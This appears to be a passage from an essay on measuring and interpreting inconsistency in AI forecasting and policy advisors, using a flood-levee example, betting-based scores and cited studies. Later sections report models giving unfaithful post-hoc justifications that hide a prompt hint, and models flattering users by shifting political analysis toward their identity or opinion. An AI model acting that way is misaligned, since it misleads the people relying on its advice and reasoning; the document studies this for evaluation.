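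If the prices were fixed, the trader could repeat a winning combination of bets without limit. So the model acts as a market maker whose prices change as the trader buys. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite.

1. The trader moves the price of the event to some value p and the price of its opposite to 1 − p, so that the two add up to 1.
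2. If the event happens, the trader earns ln p − ln a on the first market. The opposite hasn't happened, so the second market pays ln p − ln(1 − b). The total is 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)).
3. If the event doesn't happen, the same reasoning gives a total of 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b).
4. Raising p increases the first total and lowers the second, so the worse of the two is as good as possible when they are equal. That happens when p ÷ (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) ÷ √((1 − a)b).
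5. Write A for √(a(1 − b)) and B for √((1 − a)b). Then p = A ÷ (A + B), and putting this into the first total gives 2 ln(A ÷ (A + B)) − 2 ln A = −2 ln(A + B).

The guaranteed profit is therefore

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

which is the formula in the appendix of Paleka and colleagues. If b = 1 − a, the square roots add up to 1 and V is zero. If a = b = 0.6, each square root is √0.24 ≈ 0.490, their sum is 0.980, and V ≈ 0.041. The trader moves both prices to 0.5 and earns ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.041 either way.

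To allow for random variation, Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value when a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. If the model gives 0.6 to both, V is four times the threshold.

An evaluator can apply the formula directly to forecasts about the town.

| Event and its opposite | a | b | Sum | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
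| The council approves the levee this year, or doesn't | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| The river overtops the levee within ten years, or doesn't | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

Both sums differ from 1 by the same amount, but the second contradiction scores four times as high. That seems right for a flood, because the advisor put the chance of overtopping at 2% in one conversation and implied 12% in the other, a sixfold difference in risk. In the first row, the implied probabilities of approval are 0.7 and 0.6, and few decisions would depend on which is correct.

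The same method works for two answers about one event, with 1 − b in place of b. The hypothetical advisor described earlier put the chance of overtopping at 0.2 when asked about levees and 0.04 when asked about warnings. For these answers, V is about 0.070, seven times the threshold. The formula requires probabilities, so it can't score estimates of deaths prevented.

### Ten checks on forecasting models

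Paleka and colleagues started with base questions from three sources. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, had a model write others from news articles, and generated another set about events up to 2028. The first two groups had known outcomes, and the researchers used 1,000 of the news questions to measure accuracy.

GPT-4o then turned the base questions into linked sets by writing the opposite of a question or by joining two questions with "and", "or" or "given that". Random combinations would have been absurd (the researchers' example is SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production), so a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other. For each check, the researchers kept the 200 most relevant of 2,000 possible combinations. Another model call rejected sets whose questions didn't have the intended logical relation.

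The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some, such as GPT-4o-mini, gave only a number, and others reasoned first. The o1-mini model was built to reason at length. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten checks, with every question asked separately. The results below are for the questions from news articles.

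| Check | Rule | o1-mini: share failed (mean V) | GPT-4o-mini: share failed (mean V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52% (0.08) | 43% (0.036) |
| Paraphrase | Same probability in both wordings | 53% (0.06) | 27% (0.013) |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 18% (0.03) | 10% (0.005) |
| And | P(A and B) within its upper and lower limits | 23% (0.03) | 20% (0.006) |
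| Or | P(A or B) within its upper and lower limits | 48% (0.05) | 13% (0.007) |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 57% (0.07) | 38% (0.017) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 63% (0.11) | 75% (0.053) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 66% (0.07) | 88% (0.062) |
| CondCond | The same for three events | 54% (0.04) | 85% (0.084) |
| ExpEvidence | Law of total probability | 45% (0.05) | 27% (0.015) |

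Reasoning didn't make o1-mini more consistent overall. Its mean inconsistency score over all ten checks was 0.06, twice that of GPT-4o-mini. Both models did best on the Consequence check, where one event includes another. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly, so an evaluator who tested only those rules could miss most inconsistencies.

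To test whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, Paleka and colleagues compared V with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better for both. Across forecasters, the correlation between the Brier score and V on the Cond check was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions from the news. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. For all ten checks combined it was 0.62 and 0.49.

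Those last figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. As the researchers acknowledge, models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. They also tested at most fifteen set-ups.

They also tried to make a forecaster more consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model the original question and a linked one, then returns the trader's compromise price p as its forecast. If the model gives 0.7 for approval of the levee and 0.4 for its opposite, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.65. One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the corrected answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the correction,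 each time applying it to the previous round's output.

Four rounds of correction with the negation check cut GPT-4o-mini's failure rate on that check from 43% to 9%. But its failure rate on the And check rose from 20% to 65%, its mean V over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Correcting on paraphrases or on the law of total probability did less harm and improved the Brier score slightly, to between 0.171 and 0.176. The researchers found no reliable overall gain in accuracy. They didn't try all ten checks together. One round of that would take 49 model calls per question, and they estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

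Training on real outcomes may work better than correcting answers afterwards. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast events and then ran these checks on it. Betting losses fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the And check, but results on the negation check got worse.

### Other scores and how they disagree

The simplest score is the share of constraints that an advisor violates. It is easy to explain to a town council, but it depends heavily on how large a deviation must be to count as a violation. If any deviation counts, almost everything fails. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model satisfied all four constraints exactly on more than 0.206% of pairs in any domain, so a pass rate could hardly distinguish one model from another.

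The share of failures also depends on the formula used to score the answers. Besides the betting score, Paleka and colleagues calculated a second score, which compares each gap with the error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running a limited number of simulations. They set its threshold to match the betting score's on simple examples. On the same answers to the But check, o1-mini failed 63% of the time by the betting score and 80% by the second score.

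Measuring the size of each violation avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but V isn't the only possible measure. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a score that keeps the prices fixed and caps the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this score on forecasts of stock returns. In one especially incoherent set, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined. A gambler who buys the two ranges separately and sells the combined one, in equal amounts, is sure to make 0.011 per unit staked. The set can be made coherent without changing any probability by more than that same amount, and no smaller limit would work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a short proof of this known link between betting losses and distance from coherence.

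Andrews and Sarkar found that average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across 15 models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while the models' Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Guaranteed profit is therefore good for distinguishing models. For the town's floods, however, it has the same weakness as the earlier negation score, because it is 0.05 both for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and for probabilities of 0.02 and 0.88. V is better for evaluators who care about rare events.

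A third betting rule gives a different figure. Suppose an advisor forecasts 0.7 today, but the forecasts it would give after learning more average 0.6. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that an opponent could impose a sure loss of at most D ÷ (1 + D) of the advisor's starting wealth, where D is the difference between today's forecast and that average. With D = 0.1, that is about 9%. Scores from different betting rules can't be compared directly, so a report should state the rule.

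The measured size of a contradiction also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested one open-weight model and found an average negation error of 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first token, and 0.122 when the model stated the probability in words.

The natural score for implied baselines is their ratio. The levee's baseline of 2 deaths is five times the sirens' 0.4, and it would still be five times as large in a bigger town. The absolute value of the ratio's logarithm is the same whichever baseline comes first, and the evaluator can still apply the correction for chance if all the baselines are positive. But a ratio doesn't measure how many deaths are at stake. If the advisor's answers about two measures against lightning implied baselines of 0.01 and 0.001 deaths, the ratio would be 10, twice that of the flood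 measures, even though the baselines differ by less than a hundredth of a death.

Rankings need a different kind of score, since a cycle has no numerical gap. One option is to count the groups of three measures that form a cycle. Suppose an advisor compares five measures in pairs. The levee beats all the others, leaflets lose to all the others, and the other three beat one another in a circle. One of the ten possible groups of three is then circular, compared with an average of 2.5 for an advisor that picks each winner at random. This cycle wouldn't matter to a town that can afford only one measure, but a cycle among the top three would leave the town without a best option.

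Another option is to ask how much the advisor would pay to exchange one measure for another. If it would pay $10,000 to replace leaflets with sirens, $10,000 to replace sirens with the levee, and $10,000 to replace the levee with leaflets, it would have spent $30,000 to end up with leaflets again. Andrews discusses "money pump" scores like this for consumer choices. They are positive exactly when the choices are inconsistent, but a tiny change in what somebody chooses can make them jump. An older index changes smoothly but can miss some inconsistencies.

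Two advisors can rank in one order by the share of pairs they contradict themselves on and in the opposite order by the size of their contradictions. Suppose two advisors answer forty negation pairs and are consistent except where shown.

| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers | 0.5 and 0.6 on 20 pairs | 0.9 and 0.9 on 2 pairs |
| Share of pairs failed | 50% | 5% |
| Mean V over forty pairs | 0.005 | 0.051 |
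| Largest V | 0.010 | 1.02 |

Advisor A fails ten times as often as Advisor B, but Advisor B's average loss is ten times as large. Advisor A's failure rate is also sensitive to the threshold, because raising it from 0.01 to 0.011 would reduce the rate from 50% to zero.

Real models show the same pattern. On the But check, GPT-4o-mini failed more often than o1-mini, but its mean V was half as large. Potash found a similar reversal in newer models when comparing their direct probabilities with the ones implied by their answers to simpler questions. DeepSeek V4-Pro had a smaller average gap than GLM 5.3 (0.15 against 0.26, in log-odds). But DeepSeek did worse (0.27 against 0.11) on a score that corrects for rewording noise and gives large gaps extra weight. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items and persistently wrong on a few, while GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording and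 would largely average out. The uncertainty ranges of the corrected scores overlap, so more data could change the order.

Advisor B is probably more dangerous for the town, because an official who consults it will usually get compatible answers and have little reason to suspect the two that are wildly wrong.

### Combining the scores for forty pairs

Pairs that share a question aren't independent evidence. Suppose the evaluator asks about five measures and compares their implied baselines two at a time, which gives ten pairs. If only the baseline for sirens is off, four of the ten pairs fail. One bad answer out of five therefore produces a 40% failure rate, which could be mistaken for widespread confusion.

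The evaluator can spot this quickly by leaving out one measure at a time. None of the remaining six pairs fails when the sirens are left out, but three of six fail when any other single measure is left out. When there are many independent groups of questions, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random. Andrews and Sarkar did this with the dates in their stock data, because two stocks on the same day aren't independent. The town has only one river, so its forty pairs can show how an advisor behaves on that river but little about how it would behave on others.

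A score based on guaranteed profit also depends on how many questions the evaluator asks. Adding an event to the set can never lower the largest guaranteed profit, because the gambler can decline to bet on it. An advisor that has answered forty questions will therefore tend to look worse than an equally consistent one that has answered ten, so evaluators should give all advisors the same questions.

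The total also depends on the mix of constraints. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 conjunction items and 96 items that check whether an answer moves in the right direction as a quantity increases. The models violated the conjunction rule on 0% to 10% of items but moved in the wrong direction on 28% to 33% of the direction items. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 0% and 29.2%. Pooling all its items gives 19%, and averaging the two rates gives 15%. A town could not use either figure to decide which questions to avoid, so it is better to report each kind of constraint separately before combining them.

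An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Leela's evaluations were usually stable, so a chess player who looked only at the average change would miss the recommended move that lost the game. With only forty pairs, the evaluator can list the largest violations next to the average. Ranking them by how much each could change the town's decision would make sense, since a modest disagreement about the levee may lead to more deaths than a huge one about leaflets.

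Like the comparison of rewordings, betting scores can reward an advisor that gives every question the same answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks by always saying 50%. It would pass seven of their ten checks, failing only But, Cond and CondCond. For instance, it gives 0.5 to "A and B" when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cond and CondCond are the two checks whose betting scores tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions, perhaps because they are harder to pass with bland answers.

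The forecasts of the forecaster that the researchers corrected with negation may have drifted towards 50%. It improved on Consequence and Or, which a constant forecast of 50% satisfies, and got worse on all three checks that a constant 50% fails. Its Brier score also moved towards 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. However, such a drift wouldn't explain why it also did worse on And and AndOr.

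Extreme answers can be just as consistent. Andrews and Sarkar note that no combination of bets is sure to win against a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In the town, an advisor could say that every measure halves flood deaths and saves one life. Its implied baseline would always be two deaths, so it would pass every pair that compares baselines. Dividing by the spread of answers, as Oesterheld does, would expose this advisor. So would the control pair with twice as many residents, because the advisor would still say that one life is saved.

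## Deciding whether an apparent contradiction has a good reason

A score measures how far apart two answers are, but an advisor can have a good reason for a large gap and none for a small one. In one version of the town's example, the advisor's verdicts differed. It praised the levee and dismissed the sirens, although it expected both to save the same number of lives. In another version, its estimates differed, with implied baselines of 2 deaths for the levee and 0.4 for the sirens.

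Many things can justify different verdicts, because a town may reasonably care about houses, money and fairness as well as deaths. None of those concerns affects how often the river floods, so they can't justify different estimates of the flood risk. The evaluator should therefore determine whether the answers differ in their verdicts or in their risk estimates before looking for reasons.

### Reasons for different verdicts

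The table lists the usual reasons for preferring one of two measures that reduce the same risk equally. The last column gives a way to remove each difference between the measures so that the evaluator can ask both questions again.

| Reason | Policy case | How to make the two measures equal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A tram and a bus lane would remove the same number of cars, but the tram costs far more | Say that a grant pays all building and running costs |
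| Feasibility | A region short of nurses can vaccinate people in pharmacies but not at home | Say that staff and equipment for both are ready |
| Side effects | A pesticide ban prevents poisonings but shrinks harvests, while protective clothing only prevents poisonings | Describe a case where the side effect can't occur |
| Strength of evidence | Twenty trials support one school programme and a single pilot supports another | Give both the same number and quality of trials |
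| Diminishing returns and interaction | A second speed camera on a road prevents fewer crashes than the first | Fix what is already in place |
| Who bears the burden | Two taxes cut emissions equally, but rural commuters pay one and airline passengers the other | Say that the same people pay |
| Rights and legality | Compulsory quarantine and paid sick leave prevent the same number of infections | Make both lawful and voluntary |
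| Irreversibility | A reservoir drowns a valley for good, but a town can end a water-saving campaign next year | Say that the town could undo either at the same cost |
| Different readings of a vague question | "Worth it" means value for money in one answer and moral importance in the other | Replace the vague phrase with the quantity it stands for |

Levees are blamed for making people less aware of floods and encouraging them to settle on land unprepared for a large flood, according to Ding, Lin and colleagues in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that new levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. In the formula for expected deaths, D = p × n × f, a levee that attracts housing lowers p (the chance of overtopping) but raises n (the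 number of people living in the flood area).

Whether this effect cancels the higher levee's benefit depends on its size. Suppose the flood area would grow from 1,000 residents to 1,100 over ten years with the present levee, and 50% faster, to 1,150, with a higher one. Even if all the newcomers arrived on the first day, expected deaths would be 0.2 × 1,100 × 0.01 = 2.2 with the present levee and 0.1 × 1,150 × 0.01 = 1.15 with the higher one. The higher levee would save 1.05 lives, compared with 1.1 if it attracted no extra residents. It would have to double the population to cancel its benefit. The effect could be much larger over fifty years, although Georgic and Klaiber studied new levees, and the town already has one.

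Levees can also push floodwater onto other places. In flood models described by UC Davis, the Sny Island levee put up to 8 feet of extra water on Hannibal, Missouri. The Sny levee system prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, but up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. An advisor that ranked a levee below sirens could cite any of these findings.

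The town's advisor instead preferred the levee, so new building and flooded neighbours would make its verdicts harder to defend. A reason can explain a gap between verdicts only if it favours the measure that got the better verdict, as the protection of houses does here. New building also can't explain the gap between the baselines of 2 and 0.4, because it changes what would happen with the higher levee, and the baseline is the risk without the higher levee.

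### Removing the suspected difference

Suppose the advisor rates the levee 8 out of 10 and the sirens 4, and the evaluator suspects that the sirens' running costs explain the difference. The evaluator adds the same sentence to both questions: "The national government will pay all building and running costs." If the ratings become 8 and 7, the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1, and cost probably explains most of the original gap.

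An extra sentence of any kind might bring the ratings closer together, so the evaluator should also try an irrelevant one, such as "The national government will pay for the opening ceremony." The gap should then stay near 4. The evaluator can also make the suspected difference larger. If the sirens needed twice as much maintenance, their rating should fall below 4.

Some differences are hard to remove by telling the advisor to assume them away. If told "Assume that the levee doesn't protect houses", the advisor may ignore the instruction because such a levee would be odd. It's better to describe a town where the difference couldn't arise, such as one where every house in the flood area stands on stilts.

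Reasons can also overlap. If removing the cost difference closes 3 points of the gap and removing the difference in protection for houses also closes 3, the two effects can't be added together, because the gap is only 4 points. The evaluator should then remove both differences at once. Any gap that remains needs another explanation.

### Asking the advisor for its reason

Asking the advisor why it prefers the levee would be quicker. The advisor will nearly always give a reason, but models can produce plausible reasons for any answer they have already given.

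In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found this with questions that have definite answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, arguing that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model said no again in 126 of 200 answers. In one of these, it argued that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent. Either argument might look acceptable alone, but the model used each only where it led to "no".

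Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such reversed pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini met both conditions on 13.49% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on only 0.04%. Some models changed the facts instead of the argument, for example by giving one film two release dates. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may have led the models to recall different facts. This makes little difference to an evaluator, because the stated reason still didn't carry over to the reversed question.

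All these models are old, and the low rates of the best ones are encouraging. But each question had a known answer, which made a bad argument easier to avoid, whereas policy questions usually have a respectable argument on each side. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably lower the rate either. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its largest reasoning budget, its rate rose slightly, because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

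Asking an advisor for its reason before its verdict doesn't ensure that the reason produced the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe of a model's internal activity can sometimes predict its final answer before it has written any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted the hinted answer and wrote a justification for it, almost never mentioning the hint. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", the model worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

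An explanation is therefore a hypothesis for the evaluator to test. One way is to ask about the general issue in a fresh session, where the advisor has no earlier verdict to defend: "Two flood measures would prevent the same number of deaths. One is a higher levee and the other is a siren network. What, if anything, should make a town prefer one of them?" If 18 of 20 sessions mention running costs, the advisor's concern about them is stable. If every session gives a different reason, the reason in the original answer was probably improvised.

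The evaluator can also tell the advisor, in another fresh session, that a consultant praised the sirens and dismissed the levee, and ask it to explain why. If the advisor explains this reversed verdict just as fluently and without expressing doubt, it would probably have explained any verdict, so its explanation of the original one is weak evidence of a good reason.

### Applying the reason to a third measure

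If a reason the advisor gives really affects its judgments, it should affect them in other cases too. Suppose the advisor says it rated the sirens lower because of their running costs, but the evaluator suspects it preferred the levee because levees protect houses. The evaluator can test these explanations by asking the advisor to rate drainage pumps that protect houses, as a levee does, but cost as much to run as the sirens and save as many lives. The advisor should rate the pumps low if its ratings depend mainly on running costs, and high if they depend mainly on protecting houses.

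Researchers measure this idea as *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answer to a changed question. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses what the model will answer. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation. Explanations are useful only if they make the guesses more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives the same task to people as well as models, and instructs the people to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

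Comparing the guesses made with and without the explanation is essential, because a good predictor may guess correctly without it. For example, anyone who knows that the advisor favors levees might guess that it would also favor pumps.

Explanations often fail this test. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the explanations of two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not help any of five predictor models. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. This helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The study concerned unusual behaviour and mistakes, so explanations of ordinary policy advice might do better, but an evaluator shouldn't assume so.

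### Raising and lowering the same quantity

Judgments about a single measure can also be suspicious. Suppose the advisor says in one conversation that raising the levee by a metre would be a mistake, and in another that lowering it by a metre would be a mistake. These answers don't contradict each other, since the present height may happen to be best, but that would be quite a coincidence.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) turned this suspicion into a method in *The Reversal Test*. They suspected that many objections to making people more intelligent came from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for something because it is how things already are. Their evidence for this bias includes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a very reliable supply and one with a poor supply. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the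 reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's service. Among customers with the poor supply, the figures were 58.3% and 5.8%.

The reversal test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks that increasing it and decreasing it would both have bad consequences overall, they should explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Few possible values are better than all the values near them, so if the person can't explain, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

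An apparent contradiction can have a good explanation. For example, an engineer may have chosen the levee's height last year by weighing building costs against expected deaths, so we should expect it to be about right. This explanation is less convincing if the engineer did the calculation in 1960 and the river has since changed. Risk can also be a good reason, but only if the expected harm from a change exceeds the expected gain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change could also turn out better than expected.

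The most common defence of an apparent contradiction in policy is probably the cost of changing. Bostrom and Ord's example is the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system. Few people doubt that the system is better, but the switch might cost more than it is worth. This defence can justify keeping an arrangement that isn't the best one, but only if the one-off cost of changing it exceeds the lasting benefit, and people easily overstate one-off costs.

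Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test* to account for such costs. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, affordable therapy permanently raises it by just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave people cleverer than before. If using the therapy was right, and putting poison back into the water would be absurd, then there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

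An expensive measure can be worth taking to offset a loss, and worth keeping after the loss is reversed, without being worth taking today. Suppose raising a town's levee by a metre costs $10 million. If silt in the riverbed were about to reduce the town's protection by the equivalent of a metre, a loss worth $15 million, the town should raise the levee. If the silt later washed away, the town would have a metre more protection than it has today. That extra metre would be worth only $5 million, because each metre adds less than the one before, but nobody would pay to knock it down. Raising the levee today, with no silt in the river, would still mean paying $10 million for a benefit of $5 million. Asking whether to demolish the extra metre leaves out this construction cost, because the town would already have spent the money.

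The California survey suggests a better check for such cases. The evaluator describes three towns that are identical except that their levees are two, three and four metres high, and asks in separate conversations whether each town should change its levee's height. The cost of building might justify keeping all three heights. The evaluator then asks what height each town should choose if it had to replace its levee anyway. The present height should no longer matter, so an advisor that still recommends two, three and four metres is favouring whatever already exists.

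Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one, and that it can mislead when equality is at stake. If every street in the town has the same protection, giving one street more or less would make the town less equal, so someone who values equality can consistently oppose both changes.

### When values conflict

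The reasons given so far for a gap are all differences between the measures. But a philosophical argument implies that sound judgments about values may conflict even when nobody has overlooked anything.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. This holds for geography, where anyone who accepts that Paris is west of Prague but denies that Prague is east of Paris is mistaken. Queloz doubts that it holds for ethics and politics. He draws on *value pluralism*, the view that there are several distinct values, that some conflict by their nature (such as liberty and equality, or security and privacy), and that no common unit or fixed ranking can settle every conflict.

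If pluralists are right, two true statements about what a town ought to do can conflict. For example, the town ought to raise its levee to protect the people behind it, but it also ought not to, because that would push water onto a village downstream. The conflict is no reason to doubt either statement. The town has to judge which consideration matters more here. The outweighed one is still a reason for regret, and perhaps for compensating the village. An evaluator who forced the advisor to abandon one of the statements would make its advice worse.

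Some people, such as utilitarians, reject this because they hold that all values are ultimately versions of one, so any conflict has a solution in principle. Even if the pluralists are right, their argument supports citing conflicting considerations more easily than giving conflicting recommendations, because the town can't both raise the levee and leave it alone. If the advisor tells one office that protecting residents outweighs the harm to the village, and tells another that it doesn't, it has weighed the same two values differently for no evident reason. Queloz thinks that whoever has to act should do this weighing, and that human judgment has a larger role where values don't form a system. On that view, the advisor should describe the conflict to both offices in the same way and leave the decision to the council.

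That reason does not excuse contradictions between estimates of fact or probability. The river has one history and one set of banks, so statements about it must be consistent with each other, whatever anyone values. Queloz accepts this contrast between facts and values. He mentions philosophers who see science as a patchwork of models, not a single theory, but points out that all the models describe the same world.

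Uncertainty doesn't justify inconsistent estimates. An advisor may not know whether to expect 0.4 or 2 flood deaths, but it should be equally unsure when asked about levees and when asked about sirens. If it considers the two figures equally likely, its average estimate should be 1.2 in both cases.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

The advisor might also give the town's two offices different advice because it knows which office is asking. This is reasonable if the offices have different goals, but not if the advisor is telling each office what its staff want to hear, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*.

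Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two triggers for political sycophancy, the user's identity and the user's opinion. They wrote 450 dilemmas about US policy and had 13 models comment on a short, neutral news item about each. They then added a description of the user as one of nine political types, a first-person opinion that gave no clue to the user's identity, or both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

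All 13 models shifted towards the politics that the description suggested, even though the user had expressed no view. Replies from Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by up to 9 points towards the right and 7 towards the left. Most models also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models most sensitive to identity tended to be the least sensitive to opinion (the correlation across the 13 was −0.76). Llama-3.3-70B was among the least affected by identity and the most affected by opinion, while Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. An evaluator who tested only one of the two triggers could easily miss a model's strong sensitivity to the other.

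When the user gave both an opinion and an identity, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The separate shifts add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. Identity also affected the text less visibly than opinion did. The judges found that 18% of ordinary replies ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30% when the user gave an identity and 38% when the user gave an opinion. An official who mentions only a job title may therefore get a slanted answer that looks balanced.

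Some of this may be tailoring. The prompt told the models they were writing an analysis for the user it described, which a model could take as a request to suit that person. But when a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B shifted to the right by almost 7 points. They followed the stereotype over the user's own words, which is hard to defend as serving the user's goals. The sizes of the shifts are less certain, because the judges agreed less when both triggers were present. In a sample of 100 such replies, their average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings.

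What matters is whether the asker has supplied a goal, a limit or some evidence, or only a hint about what would please them.

| What the official adds | Should the recommendation change? | Should the estimate of deaths change? |
|---|---|---|
| "We can spend $2 million" | Possibly | No |
| "Protecting houses matters most to us" | Possibly | No |
| "Our last sirens failed in a storm" | Possibly | Possibly, because this is evidence |
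| "I'm a conservative" | Not if the goals are already clear | No |
| "I think levees are a waste of money" | No | No |

An advisor might justify changing its recommendation by saying that it treats "conservative" as a clue to the official's goals. The evaluator can test this by stating the goals and budget in full and then changing only the description of the official. The description then adds no information about the goals, so if the recommendation still changes, the advisor isn't tailoring it to the stated goals. If the estimate of flood deaths changes with the description, that is a fault even when the goals haven't been stated.

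### The price of a year of life

People seem to contradict themselves about saving lives too. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per life-year for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* also reports very large differences in cost-effectiveness in newer data on health, education and climate measures.

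Some ways of saving lives cost more than others, so a wide spread of costs isn't inconsistent in itself. Paying for the expensive ones while leaving cheap ones undone would be inconsistent. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, showed that in many cases nobody had paid. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency put any of the nine into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never even proposed.

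Weak evidence explains another part of the spread. The list includes two estimates for a ban on the same type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000 per life-year, and two for controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million. In each case, analysts looking at the same measure differed by about twentyfold. In some earlier work, analysts also disagreed about the value of a life, a dispute that counting the cost per life-year avoids. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies, of which 24 put a dollar value on lives saved, and 15 of those used the earnings that the person would have lost.

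Tengs and colleagues counted a future year of life as worth 5% less for each year of delay. If a toxin control prevents a cancer death thirty years from now, this discounting makes each life-year look 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 times as expensive as one that begins today. Heinzerling objects to discounting lives at all. But removing that factor would lower the toxin median only from $2.8 million to about $650,000, still 34 times the medical median.

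Heinzerling also points out that the figures leave out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems. To make the two medians equal, those omitted benefits would have to be worth about $630,000 per life-year saved, which could be true of some pollutants but seems high for the typical one. Good reasons therefore explain much of the apparent inconsistency, especially at the extreme end, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. Many separate analysts produced these estimates, so the spread doesn't show that any one of them was incoherent, but it would be harder to excuse in a single advisor's recommendations.

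### Sorting the cases

An evaluator who looks long enough can think of a reason for almost any gap between answers, so it's best to write down the possible reasons, and how much a gap must shrink to count as closed, before seeing the answers. Each apparent contradiction that remains after the checks for random variation and wording can then go through these steps.

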